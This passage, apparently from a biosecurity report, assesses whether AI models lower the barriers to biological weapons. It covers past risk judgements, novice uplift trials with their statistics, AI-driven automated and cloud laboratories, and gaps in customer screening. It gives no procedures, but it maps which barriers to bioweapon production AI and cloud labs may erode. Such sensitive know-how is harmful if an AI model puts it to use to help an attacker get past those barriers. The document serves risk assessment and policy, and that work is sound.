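In 2025 the second committee recommended an "if-then" strategy for keeping its judgement up to date. If a certain kind of data became available, the government should watch for the matching AI capability and assess the risk if that capability appeared. One of the committee's examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. The phage models come close to meeting this condition, but it is debatable whether one success in about twenty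 attempts counts as "predictably". A condition that specified a success rate and the type of virus would be less ambiguous.

### "No immediate risk" in December 2024

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research in December 2024 and concluded that current language models and biological design tools did not pose an immediate risk. For language models they relied mainly on four small studies. Three of these compared a chatbot with ordinary internet access, and none found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Peppin and colleagues left open what later models might do.

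Six months later, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training. The essay *Bioweapon.AI* contrasts the review with OpenAI's 2025 warnings and claims that the company had "reversed its own assessment".

That claim goes too far, because both statements could have been true in June 2025. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that o3, one of its strongest models at the time, was still below the High threshold. Its warning was about models it had not yet released, while Peppin and colleagues had limited their finding to existing models. Peppin and colleagues also asked whether the evidence showed that AI increased the risk, whereas OpenAI was deciding whether to prepare safeguards before such evidence existed. OpenAI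 acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions".

But by then the review's finding was of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the next model.

Peppin and colleagues also argued from today's barriers, but they did not date this argument as they dated their finding about models. The two works they cite for the "formidable barriers" facing an attacker appeared in 2013 and 2014, though their estimate of how many people have the necessary skills is more recent.

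In its 2025 post, OpenAI agreed that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was a barrier, but added that such barriers "are not absolute" and expected tools for biological synthesis to become more available. This shows why an assessor should check the age of the evidence, although it does not show that Peppin and colleagues were wrong about physical barriers. In this case, part of a judgement about AI in late 2024 rested on descriptions of laboratory work from a decade earlier.

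### The de-skilling dispute

The judgements of 2024 and 2025 were mostly reassuring. Warnings can be wrong too, and one of the oldest is that new technology will soon let untrained people make biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces this "de-skilling" prediction back to the 1980s. People have since made the same prediction about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. *What Rough Beast* describes one version, in which analysts expected cheaper DNA and standardised biological parts to change biological warfare.

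Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply cites a Soviet institute that designed anthrax and smallpox weapons for other facilities to produce. Staff at those facilities received detailed protocols and samples, but could not make the weapons until people who had worked on the designs came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. Even after the visitors had filled the gaps in knowledge, adapting the process to the site took years of further experiments, and the result differed from the original.

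Other programmes also struggled. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of a book by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all spent heavily and produced little of military value. Secrecy contributed to this, because managers had to rely on results they could not easily check. The blogger found this account convincing but had not verified the history. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Tucker, 2011) reports a similar conclusion by the researcher Kathleen Vogel, who found that social as well as technical difficulties still hinder scientists trying to repeat another laboratory's work.

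This is good evidence that written instructions were not enough, even for trained staff with state support. It is weaker evidence about newer tools, because the Soviet programme ended before most of the technologies in the de-skilling predictions existed. For AI, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on more recent experiments in which AI-written protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Those results are also limited to the models tested, and later models may make fewer errors.

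Many of the predictions did not specify who would be able to do what, or by when, so it is hard to say whether they failed. Some tasks have become much easier, and the WHO's advisers saw this happening with synthetic DNA in 2015. But an untrained person still cannot readily make a biological weapon, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a weapons programme is more than its separate steps.

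The answer also depends on the size of the attack. State programmes wanted weapons that an army could use, but some small groups have planned or carried out much smaller attacks. *Bioweapon.AI* describes an attack in Oregon in 1984, in which a religious group with little expertise made 751 people ill. It also describes two plots, in Minnesota and Cologne, whose members had made a toxin before the police stopped them. None of these came close to causing an epidemic, but they show that skill is a much higher barrier to some attacks than to others.

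Governments also create part of the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force a secret programme to buy equipment from many sources. The parts may not fit together, and the extra research can delay or stop the programme. Even the prospect of an inspection or a police raid has led programmes to halt work, move equipment and destroy material. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore favours stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

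### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of governments keeping a barrier in place. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said at a press conference that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six states had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons as well. Today nine states are usually counted as having nuclear weapons.

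Kennedy qualified this warning with the words "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban later that year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. After India's test in 1974, the main exporting countries agreed on common rules for selling nuclear technology.

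These measures helped because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and require plants large enough for inspectors to watch. Knowledge of how the weapons work spread widely over the same decades, but the material remained hard to get. Controls were only part of the reason so few states built weapons. Many governments relied on the protection of a nuclear ally, and others decided that a bomb was not worth building. Historians cannot observe how the same period would have gone without the treaty, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

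Kennedy's warning overestimated how many countries would get the bomb, but governments spent the following decades strengthening the barriers of 1963, partly because of warnings like his. His overestimate therefore doesn't show that he should have trusted those barriers as they stood. A warning can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, because it may have prompted people to act. An assessor who relies on controls has to ask whether someone will keep funding and enforcing them throughout the period of use.

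The comparison with biology is also limited because biology has no obvious single material, like enriched uranium, whose control would block most routes to a weapon.

### What a hand-picked record can show

These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because surprising failures are more likely to be remembered. People remember the horsepox synthesis because it was startling, but few would write about a committee whose 2005 judgement that a barrier was firm still held twenty years later. A fair test would collect every published judgement from a given period and define what counts as a mistake before looking at what happened. Even this test would favour predictions with no deadline, such as "it will become easier one day", over claims such as "no available tool can do this", which can become false within months.

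The record is more useful for showing how people misread judgements. Recent events prompted reassessments of three judgements, made by the WHO, the National Academies, and Peppin and colleagues, but none of the three was plainly contradicted. The WHO's advisers had already said that the smallpox virus could be re-created. The other two judgements described the tools available at the time, and within about six months a new result or warning had appeared that readers needed to know about. People may use a model for much longer than that, especially an open-weight one.

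### Why the absence of attacks is weak evidence

A simpler argument that the barriers are high is that no small group is known to have killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon, although the idea has been familiar for decades.

How much past failures show about a barrier depends on how many groups have seriously tried to pass it. Suppose there have been five independent attempts. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all five would fail is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If each had a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Five failures therefore favour the 1% figure by a ratio of only 1.6 to 1, even though the two figures differ tenfold. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should end up about 62% confident in the lower one.

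Five failures are too few to rule out weak barriers, since by the usual 95% standard they are compatible with a chance of success as high as 45% per attempt. The real number of attempts is also unknown. If secret failures could be counted, they would strengthen the case for high barriers. Half-hearted attempts that observers mistake for serious ones weaken that case.

A plot may also fail because of a barrier other than the one being assessed. Aum Shinrikyo's 1993 anthrax attack failed for technical reasons, but in the Minnesota and Cologne plots the police intervened after the plotters had made the toxin. An assessor who attributes the Minnesota and Cologne failures to a lack of laboratory skill will overestimate how much the difficulty of the laboratory work protects us. And if hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, a long period without one may be due mostly to a lack of intent rather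 than to high barriers.

All of these attempts also took place before people could ask a capable AI model for help. Even a complete count of failures would only provide an estimate of the chance of success at the time, and researchers would have to measure separately how much AI changes that chance.

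## What novice trials measured, and when

Researchers run controlled trials to measure how much AI changes a novice's chance of success. One group gets AI models and the internet, a second group gets only the internet, and both attempt the same work. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large difference in results is probably due to the models. But a trial measures uplift only for the models, equipment and people in it, and its results may appear many months after the tests.

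### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and staff told them what to achieve but not how.

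The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The models initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group did so, and four in the group with models. The success rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research nonprofit that ran the trial:

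| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session (80% with models, 63% without). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without.

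Getting further in this trial may matter even for participants who didn't finish. The trial stopped after eight weeks, and Righetti estimated that most successful attacks would come from people who persist for a year or more.

The table also shows that multiplying average success rates can mislead. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus task. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at the other two tasks, about 2% of the internet group (0.12 × 0.18) and 3% of the group with models would have completed all three core tasks. The actual share was about three times as high in the internet group and nearly twice as high in the group with models, because people who managed one hard task tended to manage the other.

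### How wide the interval is

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the internet group's 6.6% is the baseline, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of between 1.6% and about 17%. So even for the summer of 2025, the main result is consistent with models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

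The top of that range is nearly 11 percentage points above the baseline, so the range just includes the 10-point rise that Righetti assumed among science and engineering graduates in his main scenario. The trial does not test that scenario directly, because the scenario concerns a harder task and a longer period.

The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

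The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence). The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this method after the main analysis proved weak, so it deserves less confidence than a test registered in advance.

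For the three core tasks together, which include the DNA work where models did not help, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The 1.42 figure is a prediction for a task outside the trial, so cubing it to get about 2.9 does not show that AI nearly triples the chance of completing all three core tasks.

### Other trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a much smaller laboratory study. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also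 helped anyone who got stuck, so the study's advice on designing trials is more useful than its results.

Effects are much larger when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks, including questions on troubleshooting experiments with viruses. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert results, they also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. The results came out in February 2026, but the tests took place around May 2025, since Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through them.

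One of the question sets in that study was the Virology Capabilities Test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the best model in the test's original evaluation already answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong before looking for the cause, but a troubleshooting question already describes the problem.

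The other large study concerned planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of a pre-release model for Amazon, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The 527 participants, who had little or no training in the relevant science, wrote attack plans on paper, and experts graded them without knowing which ones had AI help. Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least concerning uplift.

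Because the standard is strict, a model can provide some uplift and still be found to give "no material uplift." In the chemical plans, for instance, the model's help with the operational side of revisions came close to the threshold. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and that the new version no longer met the threshold in any area.

Two earlier planning studies are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between plans made with and without them. OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild and non-significant benefit.

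| Study | Participants and comparison | AI models | Tested | Published | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work; 77 novices with models, 76 with internet only | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory work; 5 novices with a model, 5 with internet only | ChatGPT o1 | Before mid-December 2025 | December 2025 | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt; no interval |
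| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and computer tasks; 57 novices, with models or internet only | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | Around May 2025 | February 2026 | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans; 527 non-experts, with a model or internet search only | One pre-release model | Before July 2026 | July 2026 | Material uplift for radiological plans only; no overall ratio |

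### What the designs hold fixed

A trial has to hold most other conditions constant to isolate the effect of the models, but each of those conditions could change while a model is in use.

The participants in the 2025 laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory, so their results estimate the chance of success for someone who has already obtained the materials and set up the equipment. They also did the work by hand, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate what would happen if people connected the models to tools that automate laboratory work.

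The planning study gave its imaginary attacker a fixed budget of $7,500 in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios. An expert who grades such a plan's chance of success has to judge, at least roughly, what that sum can buy now. If equipment became cheaper, the plan might deserve a higher grade even though neither it nor the model had changed.

The laboratory trial also gave participants only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, which is a short time for someone learning alone. They could not study at home.

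Users' experience with AI is harder to hold constant because it grows on its own. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. Yet 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were often failing to get or accept the best answers available. As users become more skilled, the same model could give more uplift.

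In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed with the cells. The group with access to the models also became less convinced that they were helping between the second week and the eighth. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Uplift can differ greatly between models released on the same day, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 planning trial by Anthropic in which Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times and Sonnet 4 gave 1.70 times. Each condition had only eight to ten people, so some of that gap may be chance.

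### From mid-2025 models to late-2026 models

The laboratory trial does not show that the models current in late 2026 give novices no uplift. It tested models from mid-2025, and its interval is too wide to establish that even those gave none. It has no data on whether later models are more helpful at the bench.

Some of the failures look fixable with better models. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. If a later model usually got these details right, more people might complete the DNA task, in which fewer than 20% of each group succeeded.

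But the trial does not show that later models will give large uplift either. Correct supplies would not help a novice who contaminates them. Novices may also be unable to tell good advice from bad or not know what to ask, and a model with better answers may not solve those problems.

The trial's most durable result may be the internet group's rate. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%.

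Once they knew the results, the respondents expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have been right to lower their forecasts by that much, or they may have overreacted to one noisy result. Parry and colleagues asked them to assume the same design and tasks with newer models, so the forecasts don't account for changes in how people do laboratory work.

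Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The list of human studies that Gupta and colleagues compiled in July 2026 includes no laboratory trial after the one from summer 2025. Part of the difficulty is that new models come out before a trial is finished. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), notes that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

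The same author proposes repeating such trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The author acknowledges that this would suit only models that a developer can correct after release, which excludes open-weight models.

### Does tacit knowledge still hold novices back?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence on laboratory skill. Brent and McKelvey, whose RAND paper gives examples of laboratory guidance from current models, think people overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

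Jia and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree on basic bench skills. They argue that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. Around 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* takes the opposite view. It compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which apprentices learn by failing many times in front of someone more skilled. On this account, a novice working alone lacks the most important means of improving, and the iGEM students are weak evidence about such novices because they usually have teachers.

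The laboratory trial partly supports each side. People usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it in eight weeks with no mentor and no AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such skills need an apprenticeship. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with free equipment and supplies, so something else still held them back in the summer of 2025, with or without AI.

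Participants may have failed for reasons other than a lack of tacit knowledge. They had to work out which procedure to follow and which supplies to use, and in the DNA task many of the models' errors concerned facts that someone could have written down. Jia and colleagues mainly discuss people who follow documented instructions. They also estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, so a low completion rate after 156 hours does not contradict them.

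The trial could have helped to settle this by giving another group correct written procedures. If that group had still failed at the same rate, they would have lacked skill or practice. If most had succeeded, the main obstacle would have been finding the right instructions, which is what better models are most likely to help with.

### A trial for a moving barrier

To learn how a model's uplift changes as a barrier falls, researchers would have to vary the barrier as well as access to the model. They could randomly assign novices to four groups. Two groups would do harmless tasks by hand, one with an AI model and one with only the internet. The other two would do the same tasks through an automated laboratory, in which machines carry out experiments from software instructions, again with and without the model.

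The main comparison would be between the model's uplift in the automated laboratory and its uplift at the bench. Here are three invented sets of results, with the share of each group that succeeds:

| What automation does | By hand, internet | By hand, model | Automated, internet | Automated, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the handling easier for everyone | 6% | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| Also lets the model direct the machines | 6% | 9% | 20% | 60% |
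| Supplies the same help as the model | 6% | 9% | 20% | 21% |

Absolute uplift by hand is 3 percentage points in every row. In the automated laboratory it is 10 points in the first row, 40 in the second and 1 in the third. Relative uplift stays at 1.5 times in the first row, as the chain model predicts when automation eases a barrier that the AI model does not affect. In the second row it rises from 1.5 times by hand to 3 times in the automated laboratory, because the AI model now helps with a barrier that it could not lower before.

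By the standards Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, detecting the small uplift in work done by hand, from 6% to 9%, would take about 1,300 people per group. But if the results looked like the second row, about 35 per group would be enough to detect that absolute uplift is higher in the automated laboratory. A trial of moderate size could therefore detect the most worrying pattern, even if it could not measure the others precisely.

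Researchers could learn more from each participant by scoring every step instead of only the final result. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. But as the larger trial shows, there is little to compare if almost nobody succeeds with AI either. A task that perhaps a fifth of the internet group could complete would leave room for the success rate to rise or fall.

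One round of this trial would still measure the barrier at only one point in time. To track how the barrier changes, researchers would have to repeat the trial each year with new novices and whatever laboratory services were then available. They should also keep testing the oldest model alongside the newest. If uplift from the old model grew from year to year, the cause would have to be the laboratories, the software around the model or the users' skill, because the model's weights would be the same. An open-weight model would suit this role because no developer could withdraw it partway through the series.

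## What automated laboratories do and what people still do

Participants in the novice trials worked by hand, but since 2023 researchers have been connecting automated laboratories to language models that choose the experiments. A person without hands-on skills might one day get laboratory work done by describing it. How close that is depends on what the machines can do, what work people still do, and who can use the machines.

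### How an AI-run laboratory works

An AI-run laboratory repeats a cycle of four steps, each of which takes over some human work:

1. An AI model receives a goal and proposes a batch of experiments, which is part of a research scientist's job.
2. Software checks that the laboratory can carry out the proposal and converts it into instructions for each machine. Without it, an engineer would have to write the instructions and schedule the equipment.
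3. Robots measure out liquids, move samples between instruments and keep them at the right temperature for the right time. This replaces a technician's practised hands.
4. Instruments measure the results and send the data back to the model, which analyses them and proposes the next batch. This replaces some of a scientist's skill in interpreting results.

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink wrote that more advanced laboratory robots might remove the barrier of hands-on skill, or muscle memory, in the longer term, though he gave no date. He also noted that secret weapons programmes had struggled to coordinate large teams, so a system that let a few people do the work of many would lower an organisational barrier too.

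Coscientist, an early system of this kind from the same year, used GPT-4 to design, run and improve chemical reactions on automated equipment, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Some later systems handle living material. BioMARS, which has two robotic arms, writes its own protocols, grows cells, moves them to fresh containers and detects procedural errors, with results comparable to manual work.

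Laboratory work is still hard for robots that have to see and grip things as a person does. *AutoBio* (Lan et al., 2026) tested robot-control models in a simulated biology laboratory and found significant gaps in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions. Other laboratories avoid much of this difficulty by keeping samples in standard plastic plates that every machine can move.

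### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs a cloud laboratory of this kind in Boston. Each instrument sits on its own cart, and robotic arms and a track move plates between the carts. In February 2026, Ginkgo and OpenAI reported that they had connected the laboratory to GPT-5. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

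The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, in which the contents of broken-open bacteria produce the protein in a liquid mixture. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and at that scale ingredients become the limiting expense.

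GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and the laboratory tested about 36,000 of them over six months on more than 580 plates. Each plate held 78 mixtures, in four copies each, along with controls. All the tests were variations on one procedure, in which GPT-5 changed the ingredients and their amounts while the machines carried out much the same steps each time.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

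Some of the saving probably came from the standard set-up for the new reactions rather than from GPT-5's choices. That set-up used less bacterial extract and less DNA, which together made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The cost figures come from follow-up tests in small tubes, which the researchers describe as manual.

Smith and colleagues write that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies in the experiments. Outside the experiments themselves, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, because the team had decided not to give GPT-5 that job. The team also made the bacterial extract, hired a company to produce the DNA in bulk, and bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested.

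They also had to make the measurements reliable. In the first round, results for identical mixtures varied by more than 40% on some plates. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand, and the team changed several of them. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

Before the fourth round, the team improved the DNA and the extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data, and Jewett's paper on the earlier record. The results improved sharply, but the team made all these changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one helped.

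Only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had obvious, serious design flaws. In one, the volumes added up to more than the limit, and in the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. This count excludes designs that the checking software had already rejected. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would not pass.

The researchers also tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins. A standard test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. So even within cell-free synthesis, a recipe tuned for one protein may need more work for another.

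### AutoDNA

AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. Its builders described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* ("Shanghai Jiao Tong University builds the AI-native scientific laboratory AutoDNA"), several AI agents divide up each request. They search the literature, choose reagents, plan the procedure, write code for the machines, analyse the results and adjust the plan.

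AutoDNA automates writing the instructions for the machines, which Ginkgo's staff did themselves. Its builders gave the AI model a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a common way to send commands to all of them. The model can then combine instruments from different manufacturers without handling each one's controls separately.

In one demonstration, the laboratory wrote digital data into DNA, stored the DNA and read the data back. Wataru Nakamura reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* ("How far can AI work in the laboratory?", WirelessWire News, 2026) that this took 11,382 machine operations and that the team recovered the data without errors. The system can coordinate more than 20 kinds of instrument.

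Such a long run would rarely finish if every fault ended it. To have an even chance of completing 11,382 operations without a fault, the laboratory could average no more than about one fault in 16,400 operations. A technician who can clear a fault and restart the work therefore matters much more in a long experiment than in a short one.

Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare reagents, replenish supplies and deal with a few equipment failures. They also interpreted some of the results.

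The demonstrations covered only experiments on DNA and RNA, not on cells or animals, so the machines did not have to keep anything alive. Turner also points out that the paper does not show that novices could do dangerous biological work, or measure how much the system would help them.

### Whose skill the laboratory still needs

The table compares the human work in the two projects. The last column shows who would probably do each job if an outside customer ordered a standard service from a cloud laboratory.

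| Job | GPT-5 with Ginkgo | AutoDNA | For a cloud laboratory's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and setting up | Ginkgo built the laboratory and wrote every machine protocol | Researchers built and configured it | Provider |
| Preparing reagents | Staff made the extract and solutions; a supplier made the DNA in bulk | People prepared them | Mostly the provider |
| Restocking | Staff loaded and unloaded supplies | People replenished supplies | Provider |
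| Faults and repairs | The team corrected unreliable solutions and a gap in the software's checks | People dealt with a few equipment failures | Provider |
| Interpreting results | GPT-5, with guidance and checks from people | AI agents, with people for some results | Customer, perhaps with an AI model |

People still prepared the reagents and repaired the machines, so laboratory skill remains as much of a barrier as before for anyone who would have to build and run such a laboratory. A customer, however, does not need to know how to do this work. Turner says of AutoDNA that human expertise supports the system even when the person requesting an experiment has none.

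Customers still have to choose a sensible experiment and recognise a wrong result. AI models help with both, though not reliably. The benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests models on designing pieces of DNA for laboratory use and writing the procedures to make them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had pass rates between about 17% and 44%, depending on the measure and how much reasoning it used. Each attempt cost a few dollars at most, so an expert could ask for several designs and discard the bad ones, but a novice might not know which to discard.

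Automated laboratories can also produce results that specialists later dispute. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* gives the example of the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which combines robots with an AI agent. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. A correction followed after outside researchers questioned the results.

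### Who can use a cloud laboratory

Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science — they're here*, wrote that two American companies, Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos, in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use a full set of laboratory instruments and reagents.

In practice, cloud laboratories have been harder for outsiders to use. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only a handful of commercial providers open to outside scientists or start-ups. RAND counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, but most of these probably serve only their owners, according to the post. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software, and users have to consult its staff to get a new procedure running.

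Prices have since fallen for some standard tasks. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells laboratory work online through Ginkgo Cloud Lab, where tests of protein production start at $39 a sample and growing a glowing picture costs $25 a plate. Most results take five days to three weeks, and AI agents can place orders. At $39 each, 100 samples cost $3,900, a small fraction of the reported price of an Emerald contract, though the two purchases are not equivalent.

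The list of tasks is short, and nearly all of them involve making, purifying or measuring proteins. According to Ginkgo's launch announcement, customers can also request other work by describing a procedure in ordinary language, and an AI agent will assess whether the laboratory's more than 70 instruments can run it and what it would cost.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that cloud laboratories generally suit procedures built from an established set of operations. They are a poor fit for unusual work needed only a few times, and the forum post's author argues that much of the biology that could be misused is of this kind. But the range of work they suit may grow. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that Ginkgo has suggested adding work on human cell lines and microbes. Ginkgo's stated goal is to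 let customers order any experiment they could do at a bench to develop a biotechnology product, if the equipment and reagents exist.

Whether Ginkgo gets there depends partly on demand. Hoodline (2026) reported in March that the company had ended 2025 with about $423 million in cash and securities, but that analysts still wanted to see customers pay for cloud experiments in large volumes. According to the forum post, Ginkgo and Emerald each probably had few customers. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* acknowledges that many automated systems are underused because their makers designed them for one or two procedures. If demand stays low, these services may become cheaper and broader more slowly than the technology would allow.

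### How much providers check

A cloud laboratory's staff can ask customers what they want and why. The forum post's author thinks that anyone who tried to order dangerous work would face awkward questions. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes some of Emerald's technical controls, which verify users' identities and check commands against a list of authorised experiments.

Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, are less confident about such controls. They note that a state or group might use a cloud laboratory because it lacked equipment or wanted to hide its work. They write that in most cases the service would help with only certain steps of a weapons programme. But they considered screening at the time too limited to reliably deter a determined customer who hid their identity and intentions. Newer companies also often know little about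 their duties under export-control law.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that providers verify customers and screen the genetic material and procedures that customers order. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports a similar proposal for customer checks and a security consortium of providers, like the one that synthetic DNA companies have formed. International cooperation would help because someone in one country can design an experiment that robots carry out in another.

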